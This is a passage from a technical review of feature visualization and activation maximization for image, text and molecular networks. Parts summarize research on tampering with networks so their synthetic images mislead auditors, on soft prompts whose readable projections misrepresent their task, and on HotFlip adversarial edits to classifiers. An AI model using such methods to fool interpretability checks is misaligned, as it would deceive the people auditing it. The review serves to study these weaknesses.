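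That assumption can fail completely. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a unit's synthetic image has nothing to do with its response to photographs. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The researchers add a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of an optimization. They then connect three new units:

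B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a constant at least as large as the highest activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and C equals F, and the new unit A responds to feathers. During gradient ascent E is 0, which makes C zero and B equal to D. The search then climbs towards a donut, and a researcher who looks only at the picture concludes that A detects donuts.

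The classifier can easily tell synthetic images from photographs, because a search that starts from noise never passes through anything resembling a photograph. It was right on 99.49% of held-out images. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet such a circuit, they could swap the units' synthetic images in any way they chose, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a slightly different circuit, they made the units' synthetic images show the Mona Lisa.

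Their second method needs no classifier. They added a term to the output of each unit in a layer that takes effect only above a threshold, which they set too high for any photograph in the training set to reach. Optimized images usually activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do. This is normally a sign that the search has succeeded, but here it takes the images past the threshold, and from then on the search mostly increases the added term. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

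Such tricks don't require added components. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) further train a network's existing parameters so that the search for one unit ends at an image they chose. In one experiment, they made the picture for the "wolf spider" output of a ResNet-50 look more like a Dalmatian. Over 100 runs of the search, their method brought the pictures closer to the Dalmatian than another manipulation method, ProxPulse, did. It also preserved more of the network's accuracy.

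All these methods require someone who can alter the network and wants to deceive. They are therefore a concern when a regulator relies on synthetic images to audit a company's model, but they are weak evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that a trick is easy to detect once it is known, and that the original donut and feather units still have their ordinary pictures. Photographs can be manipulated too, since other researchers have altered networks so that a unit's top-activating dataset examples change while its synthetic image stays the same.

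### A check on ordinary networks

Geirhos and colleagues compared how synthetic images and photographs activate the layers of an unaltered GoogLeNet. They picked ten of its output classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and recorded the activations in every layer. They used a rank correlation to measure how similarly two images activate a layer, and rescaled it so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is that of two photographs of different classes.

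In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same class was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. To test whether this was because synthetic images are unlike anything in the training data, the researchers also examined photographs of objects from outside the network's 1,000 classes. Two such photographs of the same kind of object produced more similar activations in most layers than a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph of the same class did.

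Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, which seems stronger than the evidence allows. Low similarity in early layers isn't surprising, because a synthetic image has different edges and colours from a photograph even if it shows the same object. It is more serious in the middle layers, which should respond to parts of objects. But a synthetic image can activate a "cat" unit through an unusual path in the network and still correctly show that the unit responds to cats. The check also covered only one network's output units, whose features are already known from their class labels.

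A synthetic image could pass this check and still mislead a viewer about what a unit detects. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow in a meadow would activate the layers much as a photograph does, but a viewer might conclude that the unit detects cows.

### How little a maximum guarantees

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a unit's extremes. They treat the unit as a function f whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. An observer learns the inputs with the lowest and highest activation and the two activations themselves, f_min and f_max, and then has to predict f(x) for every other input. Someone who always guesses the midpoint between f_min and f_max can never be wrong by more than

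(f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem states that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error, even if the observer knows that f is a neural network. For any unit and method, there is another possible unit with the same extremes on which the method's largest error is at least this big.

A unit with a single input number shows why. Suppose its activation is lowest at 0.2 and highest at 0.8. One possible function stays at the minimum until 0.5, then rises to the maximum at 0.8. Another starts rising at 0.2, reaches the maximum at 0.5 and stays there. The observer receives the same information about both, but at 0.5 one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. A second theorem shows that the observer also can't reliably tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Reliable prediction requires much stronger knowledge, such as that f is a straight line in one input.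 The observer could also tell which extreme is closer if they knew that f changes very slowly.

These worst-case results measure the largest error over all possible inputs, most of which look like static, and don't account for which functions training on photographs tends to produce. Geirhos and colleagues leave that as an open problem. The results therefore don't contradict the experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance. The theorems also apply to the top-activating photographs, so they give no reason to prefer those photographs to synthetic images.

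If simple functions are easier to infer from their extremes, units that behave more linearly should be easier to understand. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, the researchers compared how well people had interpreted each unit with how sharply the gradient turned during the first steps of ascent. Units whose gradients turned less were somewhat easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and human accuracy. A second measure of linearity showed no significant relation, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

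### Pictures as hypotheses

Feature visualization works for images in a limited sense. For convolutional networks, it fairly reliably produces pictures that suggest what a unit might detect, and these suggestions are right often enough to help people recognize the photographs that activate the unit most strongly. But the pictures don't establish what the unit detects, and on average they have helped people no more than photographs have. Optimized text would meet the same standard if readers could use it to pick out strongly activating passages more often than chance, even if passages from a corpus helped them more.

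Feature visualization is therefore most useful at the start of an investigation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* reports that the optimized images for one SAE latent of a diffusion model clearly showed a human figure, as did the dataset examples. But the latent is most active at three points in the image-generation process, and at one of them the optimization produced only plain images.

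Agreement of this kind makes a hypothesis more plausible, but both kinds of evidence come from inputs that activate the unit strongly. If a picture suggests that the unit responds to feathers, a researcher can test this by measuring its activation on photographs of feathers without birds and of birds whose feathers are hidden.

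## Why gradients guide the choice of tokens badly

Gradient ascent easily finds optimized images. Representing tokens as one-hot vectors gives text a gradient too, but that gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to the input, and replacing one token with another is a much larger change.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Let x be the one-hot vector for one position in the text and M the embedding table, so that the token's embedding is

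e = xM

Write g for the gradient of the activation f with respect to e. It is as long as an embedding, typically a few thousand numbers in a large model. By the chain rule, the gradient for vocabulary entry v is

∂f/∂xᵥ = eᵥ · g

where eᵥ is the row for token v. The entry is large if the token's embedding points in the direction in which the activation rises. A gradient with 50,000 entries may look like 50,000 separate measurements of the network, but the network supplies only g. Everything else comes from a table that is the same for every unit and every text.

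Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used these entries to estimate the effect of a swap, which replaces one token with another. A swap subtracts 1 from the old token's entry in x and adds 1 to the new token's entry, so the estimated change is

f(new) − f(old) ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g = ∂f/∂x_new − ∂f/∂x_old

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient g at every position, and multiplying g by the embedding table then gives an estimate for every possible token swap. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, this replaces a separate forward pass for each swap.

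Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. In a news item about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. A search that kept the ten most promising versions at each step made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the items. So the gradient-based estimate can guide a search over text, at least when the text is a string of characters and the search starts from a real news item.

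### How a long jump defeats the estimate

The estimate is the first term of a Taylor expansion. The next term depends on how quickly the gradient itself changes, and it grows with the square of the distance between the two embeddings. Suppose that each embedding is a single number, with token A at 0, B at 1 and C at 3, and that the activation is

f(e) = e − 0.4e²

At A the slope is 1, so the estimated change for each swap equals the distance to the new token. The table compares the estimates with the true changes, first for swaps from A and then for swaps from C, where the slope is −1.4.

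| Swap | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1 | +0.6 |
| A to C | +3 | −0.6 |
| C to A | +4.2 | +0.6 |
| C to B | +2.8 | +1.2 |

A search that always made the swap with the highest estimate would alternate between A and C forever and never reach B, which has the highest activation of the three.

A pixel with the same activation function would not have this problem. One brightness level is 1/255 of the range from black to white, and the estimate for a step of that size from 0 is wrong by only 0.16%. If a larger step overshoots, the search can take a smaller one. The search would settle at 1.25, where f is highest, but no token lies there.

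Real embeddings have many more dimensions, and the curvature varies by direction, but the estimate has the same weakness. It is highest for tokens whose embeddings lie far along g, and the neglected terms also tend to be largest for those long jumps. Cardoso and colleagues found the estimate noisy on SAE latents, though its top-ranked tokens included a disproportionate share of the biggest improvements. Practical methods therefore use it only to choose candidate tokens, then run the model on each one.

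The problem isn't specific to language. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* applies the same estimate to single-letter changes in RNA and warns that the gradient represents only an infinitesimal change, not a full substitution. As a better approximation, it averages gradients along the straight line between two inputs. For a single swap, this average gives the exact change:

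f(new) − f(old) = ∫₀¹ (e_new − e_old) · g(e_old + α(e_new − e_old)) dα

In the example, the slope falls steadily from 1 at A to −1.4 at C, so it averages −0.2, and multiplying this by the jump of 3 gives the correct change of −0.6. Averaging the slope doesn't help a search over tokens, because it requires several gradients for each swap, whereas running the model once with the new token gives the same number.

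When an SAE sets a latent to zero, the latent's gradient is normally zero too, so every token swap has the same estimated effect. A researcher can instead maximize the value computed just before the latent is set to zero. This restores a gradient, but far from the right input, that gradient may have little to do with the feature. Some latents respond to only one token in the vocabulary, and Cardoso and colleagues compare finding it to looking for a needle in a haystack.

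### Words made of two tokens

Even with perfect estimates of the effect of each single-token swap, the search can still stop at a poor local optimum. Suppose a unit responds strongly to the word "marzipan", which the vocabulary splits into "marz" and "ipan", and weakly to other words about sweets. The text "almond cake" might have an activation of 3, "marz cake" 2, "almondipan" 1 and "marzipan" 10. Starting from "almond cake", swapping in either half of "marzipan" lowers the activation, so a search that accepts only improvements never reaches the whole word.

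A search could try two swaps at once, but the gradient doesn't help to find the right pair. The first-order estimate for two swaps is just the sum of the estimates for each:

Δf ≈ (e_marz − e_almond) · g₁ + (e_ipan − e_cake) · g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients at the two positions. Nothing in this sum can express that "marz" and "ipan" have a much larger effect together than separately. That information is in the second derivatives that involve both positions, which the estimate leaves out. The same difficulty arises whenever a unit needs several tokens in combination, for example a name and the right context for it.

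This stops a search less often when the unit responds strongly to fragments. The neuron for "for example" that Thompson and colleagues studied also responds strongly to "exmaple" and "For exampl,", so a search can reach the phrase through many similar strings. Their searches still got stuck so often that they discarded most of the candidate prompts at regular intervals to let the search start afresh. The results also depend on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran a search three times from the same starting prompt, the median gap between the best and worst results was 20% of the unit's highest activation on the corpus.

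### The number of neighbours

The number of possible prompts is a poor explanation for the difficulty of the search, because other kinds of input have far more versions. Gosai, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*, note that a stretch of DNA 200 letters long has more possible sequences than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Protein engineering* puts the number of possible sequences for a protein of 100 amino acids at about 10¹³⁰.

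| Input | Choices per position | Positions | Possible inputs | Inputs one change away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 50,000 tokens | 12 | 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ | about 600,000 |
| DNA | 4 nucleotides | 200 | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | 600 |
| Protein | 20 amino acids | 100 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁰ | 1,900 |
| Colour image | 256 brightness levels | 150,528 | more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ | about 38 million |

Of the four inputs, the prompt has the fewest possible versions. The image has the most versions and the most neighbours, meaning inputs that differ from it in one place, but with a reliable gradient, a search doesn't need to try them. Like the prompt, DNA and proteins can't change in tiny steps, but they have so few neighbours that a search can run the network on many of them.

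Prompts have neither advantage. If a model processed 10,000 prompts a second, which takes a lot of hardware for a large model, checking every neighbour of a single prompt would take a minute. The search needs many such rounds. Checking every pair of swaps, as the "marzipan" example requires, would mean running about 165 billion prompts, which would take six months. If this analysis is right, activation maximization should work much better on discrete inputs with a small alphabet.

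### Activation maximization on DNA and proteins

Biologists have tried this by training networks to predict a property of a molecule from its sequence, such as how strongly a piece of DNA activates a gene, and then searching for the sequence with the highest prediction. *Generating and designing DNA with deep generative models* (2017) adapted activation maximization to DNA by letting each position hold a mixture of the four letters during the search.

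Linder and Seelig (2021), in *Fast activation maximization for molecular sequence design*, developed a faster method, Fast SeqProp, which keeps an adjustable probability for every letter at every position, draws a sequence from these probabilities, and runs the network on it. No gradient can pass through a random draw, so the method uses the gradient of the probabilities instead. It also rescales the numbers that determine the probabilities at each step, because once a probability gets close to 0 or 1, its gradient nearly vanishes and the letter stops changing. On five networks for DNA and RNA, Fast SeqProp came within 1% to 5% of its best result after 2,000 updates, while two earlier methods hadn't converged after 20,000.

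Gosai and colleagues tested this kind of search in living cells. They trained a network on measurements of 776,474 DNA sequences, then searched for sequences that would activate a gene in one of three types of human cell but not in the other two. They used Fast SeqProp and two methods without gradients, one that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse sequence, and one that imitates evolution. Of the resulting 36,000 sequences, 94.1% were specific to the intended cell type, compared with 73.6% of the natural sequences they had picked from the human genome using the same network. Fast SeqProp did slightly better than the other two methods, so the gradient helped, but the search also worked without it.

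In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) searched for protein sequences without using gradients. They took the idea from DeepDream and applied it to trRosetta, a network that predicts the distances between the parts of a folded protein. They started from random sequences of 100 amino acids, for which the network's predictions are vague. They then replaced one randomly chosen amino acid at a time, ran the network again, and mostly kept changes that made the predicted distances more definite. After about 20,000 steps, the predicted distances were almost always at least as definite as those for natural proteins.

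When the team had bacteria produce 129 of these designs, 27 yielded well-behaved proteins whose measurements were consistent with the predicted structures. The researchers worked out the detailed structures of three, one with a modified surface, and all three closely matched the predictions. A success rate of about one in five is remarkable for sequences that the search started at random and optimized only against a network, though it would be low for a product.

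The small alphabet made this search easier. In 20,000 steps, it could try each of the 1,900 possible substitutions about ten times, whereas the same number of steps on a 12-token prompt would cover only about 3% of the possible single-token substitutions. The target was also easier to reach because any definite structure would do. Different random starts led to different proteins, so a local optimum was usually good enough. A unit that responds only to one phrase has far fewer good optima.

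### Smoothness without continuity

Even with a small alphabet, a search can be difficult if the activation changes abruptly from one input to the next. Proteins that bind to DNA usually still bind, but less strongly, when one letter of their binding site is wrong. A network that has learned this should respond a little to a partial site, and a search can then complete the site letter by letter. In text, however, one token can carry the whole meaning of a phrase, and half a word may have no effect on the activation.

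This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* reports that its search for DNA sequences sometimes failed to converge, depending on its starting values, and suggests that the optimization landscape is rugged. The search adjusted continuous numbers rather than whole letters, so discrete jumps can't have caused the failures. The classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked was also far from smooth. In examples they selected, changing "local" to "loral" moved the word's internal representation closest to "moral" and "coral", and changing "talk" to "taln" moved it closest to "tall" and "tale". Their search succeeded anyway, probably because it had few characters to choose from and only needed to change the classifier's answer, not find its maximum.

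### The same need for a prior

In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) looked for proteins that join into symmetrical rings and clusters. They used much the same search as Anishchenko and colleagues, but with a different network, AlphaFold2. The search found designs whose structures AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence, but when the team tried to produce 150 of them in bacteria, almost none yielded a significant amount of soluble protein. Wicky and colleagues suspect that the search had overfitted to AlphaFold2, and they compare the sequences to the unrealistic images that activation maximization produces from image classifiers.

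They then kept the shapes from the search but replaced the sequences using ProteinMPNN, a network that generates amino acid sequences for a given shape. Of 96 new designs, 71 gave large amounts of protein, and the median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre. All seven crystal structures they solved closely matched the designs. A second structure predictor, which had failed to predict most of the original designs with confidence, succeeded with almost all the new ones. ProteinMPNN acted as a prior, much as generators do for images.

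How much a search needs a prior seems to depend on the network it optimizes against, since Anishchenko and colleagues got working proteins without a prior. Linder and Seelig saw the same variation among networks for DNA and RNA. They penalized sequences that were assigned low probability by a second network, trained on real sequences. For one task the penalty made no difference, because the optimized sequences were already at least as probable as real ones. For sequences meant to boost gene activity, the penalty lowered the median score from 3.5 to 3.25, but an independent network's score rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Part of the original score had evidently come from errors in the first network.

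These results suggest that discreteness doesn't explain everything that goes wrong with text. A search over discrete letters can find inputs with very high activations, and those inputs can still be unnatural for the same reason as optimized images. However, the molecular results provide little evidence about whether optimized text can be legible, because a protein only has to fold and nobody has to read it. Linder and Seelig did recognize known binding sites in their optimized DNA, including four for the protein CTCF when they maximized its predicted binding, but that was possible because biologists had already catalogued such sites.

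With text, a prior can also rule out most of the changes a search needs to make. The news items that Ebrahimi and colleagues altered stayed readable, and people categorized them almost as accurately as the originals (85.7% against 87.5%). But the search started from a journalist's sentences and, on average, needed to change only about 4% of the characters to fool the classifier. When the researchers swapped whole words in film reviews, they had to require the new word to be close to the old one in embedding space and to be the same part of speech. With these and similar restrictions, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

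## Optimizing soft prompts in embedding space

A researcher can run gradient ascent on a soft prompt instead of swapping tokens. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that replace the token embeddings and can take any values. The researcher converts the optimized vectors to text only at the end, and it is difficult to do this without losing the activation.

### Ascent first, tokens afterwards

When the activation stops rising, nearest-token projection replaces each vector eₜ of the soft prompt with the token whose embedding is most similar to it:

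tokenₜ = argmaxᵥ cos(eₜ, mᵥ)

Here mᵥ is the embedding of token v, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Some researchers use the dot product or distance instead. Nothing in the ascent keeps the vectors near real embeddings.

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) optimized input vectors in the embedding space of a small language network to activate its neurons. The optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest word embedding, and those nearest words activated the neurons less than phrases picked from a corpus did.

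In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues measured the loss on BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. For each of 924 neurons, 77 from each of the 12 layers, they optimized a single word vector with no regularizer. They also ran every word in the vocabulary through the model to find the real word that activates each neuron most. The optimized vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real words.

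The optimized vectors were far from every word embedding. Their average cosine similarity with the nearest one was 0.124, whereas in the same space "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". If BERT's 30,522 embeddings pointed in random directions in 768-dimensional space, an arbitrary vector would have a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest one. Real embeddings aren't random, but the optimization evidently didn't move the vectors toward words.

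At that distance, even a linear network would lose most of the activation. If a neuron's activation were proportional to how far the input extends in one direction, the best vector of a given length would point exactly that way. A word with a cosine of 0.124 to that vector would produce 12.4% of its activation, or about 10% allowing for the somewhat shorter embeddings of real words. BERT isn't linear, and even the best word produced only 3%. For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

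Interpreting the nearest words is therefore mostly guesswork. For one neuron in BERT's last layer, the nearest words by cosine similarity were "contradictory" (0.19), "cerambycidae", a family of beetles (0.17), and "conflicting" (0.16). "Contradictory" and "conflicting" suggest a feature, but we can't rule out "cerambycidae" based on similarity, because its score falls between theirs. For a neuron in the first layer, the nearest words were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate".

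### A ceiling on the activation of text

An unreadable soft prompt can still provide a number. Every text is also a soft prompt, because its embeddings are one of the sequences that the search could have reached. So for prompts of the same length,

max f over texts ≤ max f over soft prompts

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the value any text can reach. Gradient ascent may stop at a local optimum, though, so the value it finds is an estimate that could be lower than the true bound.

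In practice, the bound is more likely to be far too high. On a typical neuron in the BERT experiment, a search over single words that reaches 1.2 has nearly succeeded, even though the soft prompt reaches 42.5. The comparison is more useful for finding out why a token search failed. If a soft prompt easily excites a unit and a token search doesn't, then some input can excite the unit, and the search failed because it was restricted to real tokens.

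Baeumel and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same gap. They argue that single neurons in BERT don't encode words, and that interpreting a neuron by its most activating word is unfaithful, because words achieve only about 3% of the activation these neurons can reach. But they concede that the optimized vectors may be adversarial examples from a part of the space that has nothing to do with language. This weakens the argument considerably. Unregularized gradient ascent on pixels also produces noise, and few people would infer from that noise that a unit doesn't detect fur. The experiment also used one word at a time, so a neuron that responds to a phrase would look insensitive to words.

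### Soft prompts that read as something else

Even when every vector in a soft prompt lies close to a real token, the resulting text may not describe what the prompt does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed this for soft prompts that make a language model perform a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They chose a text in advance and minimized

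task loss + γ · (average squared distance to the embeddings of the chosen text)

with γ = 0.01. The chosen texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile. On four of the five tasks, the projected text matched the chosen one almost completely, with an overlap score of at least 94%, and accuracy fell by no more than 2% relative to an unrestricted soft prompt. One prompt sorted news items by topic with 89% accuracy, yet its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another rated film reviews and read as a line of computer code.

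A soft prompt can project to a chosen text and still perform its task because projection maps a whole region of the embedding space to each token. Vectors within a region all produce the same word, but the model receives them as different inputs, and its many layers can turn small differences into large ones. Larger models gave the search more freedom, and the loss of accuracy on film reviews fell from 1.2% in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts gave the search less freedom, and Khashabi and colleagues couldn't get a four-token prompt close to the chosen text without losing accuracy.

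They were looking for misleading prompts and started each search at the chosen text, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary search ends at a misleading prompt. In a few of their examples, the projected text hints at the real task, as when a prompt for rating reviews turned "passive sheep" into "terrible sheep". But soft prompts that projected to a correct description of their task lost about as much accuracy as those that projected to irrelevant text (1.6% and roughly 1.5%). A match between the text and the task is therefore poor evidence that the text explains the prompt.

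The result also weakens the case for rewarding soft prompts that project to fluent text. The vectors can project to a fluent sentence while their exact positions within each token's region produce the activation. A prior on the text therefore helps only if the text itself also produces the activation.

### Narrowing a mixture down to one token

To make the search end at real tokens, Poerner and colleagues optimized the one-hot vectors instead of the embeddings. They first let the entries take any value, but some became very large or negative, unlike anything the network had received in training. A softmax fixes this by turning the entries into probabilities, which makes the input a weighted average of token embeddings. However, the best average may still spread its weight over many tokens.

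Their solution was the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, developed for training networks that make discrete choices. It replaces each probability pᵥ with a weight

qᵥ = exp((ln pᵥ + nᵥ)/τ) / Σᵤ exp((ln pᵤ + nᵤ)/τ)

where nᵥ = −ln(−ln rᵥ), and rᵥ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The noise has a convenient property: the token with the largest ln pᵥ + nᵥ is exactly a random draw from p. A token with a probability of 20% gets the largest weight in 20% of the draws, so the search keeps trying tokens other than the current favourite.

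The temperature τ sets how evenly the weights spread. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and leave out the noise. At τ = 10 their weights are nearly equal, at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. At τ = 1 they are the original probabilities, and at τ = 0.1 the leading token has over 99% of the weight. Low temperatures bring the input close to a real token but make the gradients very noisy. Jang and colleagues therefore start high and lower the temperature gradually, which is called annealing. In one experiment with images they used

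τ = max(0.5, e^(−rt))

after t steps, with r = 0.0001 or 0.00001. At the faster rate, the temperature falls from 1 to its floor of 0.5 in about 6,900 steps. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduced the same technique independently, reports that annealing wasn't important in its experiments. Those experiments trained networks, though, and a search for text has to finish at actual tokens.

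Poerner and colleagues also lowered the temperature slowly. Their network, trained on 566,435 image captions, had one part that predicted the next word and another that predicted what the image looked like. They searched for five-word inputs and measured the activation after replacing each mixture with its highest-weighted word. Of the methods they tried, only the Gumbel-softmax beat the best phrases from the corpus, and the difference was statistically significant in both parts of the network. In the seven examples they print, the gain is 16% to 43%.

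The phrases are ungrammatical but partly readable. For the neuron that predicts "umbrella", the corpus gave "a woman sitting under an" (13.3) and the search gave "campbell lawn raincoat under an" (17.5). The words "under an" remained because this part of the network predicts the next word and uses the preceding grammar. Such function words rarely appeared in phrases optimized for the part that predicts images. For the neuron that predicts "race", the search revealed something that the top corpus phrase lacked. The corpus phrase mentioned only horses, while the optimized one included "horseback" and "motocycles" (the network's vocabulary contains misspellings).

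This was a modest success. The network was small and trained on captions. The output neurons in these examples already have names, which makes it easier to see sense in the optimized words. Poerner and colleagues also assumed that a higher activation means a better representation and didn't test whether people could interpret the phrases.

### The same method on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the Gumbel-softmax to BERT. They started each run from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the target neuron. In one successful run, the activation rose 31%, from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. Across runs, they couldn't consistently reach even the starting activation. Changing only one word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but not always.

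Unlike a search that accepts only improvements, this one can end with a lower activation than it started with, because at high temperatures it replaces the words of the starting sentence with mixtures. Bäuerle and Wexler plotted the activation of the mixture and that of the text formed by its top tokens. The mixture's activation was much higher at first, and the two values converged only as the temperature fell.

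They then examined a failed search for one word. They tried the entire vocabulary in that position and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. During annealing, however, "hands" had very little weight, and its weight never recovered. The search narrowed to the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly.

The earlier example with tokens A, B and C at 0, 1 and 3 shows how this can happen. A mixture of 58% A and 42% C lies at 1.25, where the activation is 0.625, slightly higher than the 0.6 of B, the best single token. B may have almost no weight at this point, and because it lies between A and C, its gradient entry is never the largest of the three. When the temperature falls, the mixture collapses to A or C, which work well together but have activations of only 0 and −0.6 alone.

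Another neuron responded strongly to "for". Bäuerle and Wexler found that the tokens closest to "for" in embedding space hardly activated the neuron. None would have been among its thirty most activating tokens. If a unit responds to a single point in the space but not to nearby points, the gradient doesn't point toward the right token until the search has almost reached it.

Both explanations are plausible, but both rest on individual cases, and Bäuerle and Wexler didn't count how many failures each accounts for. They also suggest that BERT's greater complexity may be why a method that worked for Poerner and colleagues worked so poorly here. The two experiments differ in too many other ways, including the training text and the layers studied, to confirm this.

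### Reconstructing a whole layer

The same optimization worked much better when Bäuerle and Wexler gave it a different target. They fed a sentence into BERT and recorded all the activations in one layer. Then they optimized a random sentence of the same length to minimize the difference between its activations and the recorded ones. This recovered much of the original sentence, especially from the early layers. For some later layers, the search returned "interests", "reflect" and "venues" in place of "duties", "include" and "sites", and seemingly random words in place of "for", "and" and the commas.

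They took this as a sign that their approach had no major conceptual flaw. The result does show that gradients can guide a search to real tokens, but the task is easier than maximizing a single neuron in two respects. First, the target came from a sentence, so a perfect solution made of real tokens exists. Second, the search has to match hundreds of numbers at each position. A mixture of tokens that matches a few of them will usually get others wrong, so the search is penalized for drifting away from real tokens. Maximizing a single neuron carries no such penalty, because any change that raises its activation improves the score.

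A second experiment by Baeumel and colleagues fits this explanation. For each of 100 words, they found the neurons that the word activated most, measured relative to each neuron's highest activation for any word. They then optimized one vector to maximize the group's average activation, again without a regularizer. The original word was never the nearest word to the optimized vector with groups of 10 neurons, but it was nearest in 48% of cases with groups of 100 and in 67% with groups of 250. For "crowd", the nearest words were "crowd", "crowds", "audience" and "audiences". The advantage of optimized vectors over real words also shrank, from a factor of 33 for single neurons to 1.7 for groups of 450.

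Baeumel and colleagues infer that BERT encodes a word in roughly 250 to 450 neurons. That range may better reflect how many numbers it takes to identify a word, since they chose each group of neurons by feeding in the word they hoped to recover. They acknowledge that this may seem circular. In both experiments, the extra numbers that kept the search near real words came from real words, and a researcher who wants to know what a single unit detects doesn't have those numbers.

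### Projecting during the search

Another way to keep a soft prompt useful as text is to project it at every step. If the search simply moves each vector and then resets it to the nearest token, it can get stuck. In the three-token example, a search starting at A with a step size of 0.2 moves to 0.2, returns to A, and repeats forever.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this by keeping a continuous copy of the prompt. Their method, PEZ, projects the copy to real tokens, computes the gradient for those tokens, and applies it to the copy:

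P′ = Proj(P),  P ← P − η · ∂L/∂P′

where L is a loss to minimize. Maximizing an activation instead means adding the gradient. In the example, the copy then moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, at which point the nearest token is B, and it stays closest to B for most of the later steps. Small steps add up until they change a token, and the gradient always comes from an input that is real text.

Wen and colleagues report that GPT-2 Large judged film reviews with 80.8% accuracy with no learned prompt, 93.4% with a soft prompt, and about 88% with a prompt made of real tokens. Restricting the prompt to real tokens therefore removed over 40% of the improvement. PEZ did no better here than two earlier methods that project back to tokens after every step, although its prompts worked better on some other models. Soft prompts couldn't be transferred to those models, since each model has its own embeddings.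 Many of the prompts learned for sorting news were unreadable even with a small penalty on cross-entropy, though a few contained sensible hints such as "BBC".

PEZ produced more informative words when Wen and colleagues used it to describe pictures. They used CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space, and searched for eight tokens whose vector matched that of a given image. For a night scene, the result included "milkyway" and "campfire" among strings that weren't words. Here, too, the target was a long list of numbers derived from a natural input, which may be why some recognizable words appeared.

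Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, also kept their vectors close to real tokens while searching for prompts that make a GPT model produce a chosen word. To study the embedding space, they clustered the embeddings and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". Many of these were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. When asked to repeat such strings, GPT models evaded the request, insulted the user or produced other words. For example, ChatGPT replaced "SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute".

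Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that these tokens came from web text that was largely missing from the training data, so the models had hardly learned to use them. The tokens came from the cluster centres rather than the optimized prompts, but they reveal another problem with nearest-token projection. An even mixture of many tokens also lies near the average embedding, so its nearest token may be one that has almost no meaning to the model.

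### Optimizing a label instead of an input

Gradient descent on a mixture of tokens has given clearer words when the words describe a feature instead of exciting it. Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, start with a text in which they already know where a feature is active. They ask a language model, Llama 3 8B, whether each word is an example of a certain concept, and put a mixture of tokens where the name of the concept belongs. The search adjusts the mixture p to minimize

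L = prediction error + λ₁ · (−Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ) + λ₂ · Σ pᵥ ln(pᵥ/qᵥ)

The λ₁ term is the entropy of the mixture, which is zero when one token has all the weight. In the λ₂ term, qᵥ is the probability the model assigns to token v at that position in the question, so the term penalizes unlikely labels.

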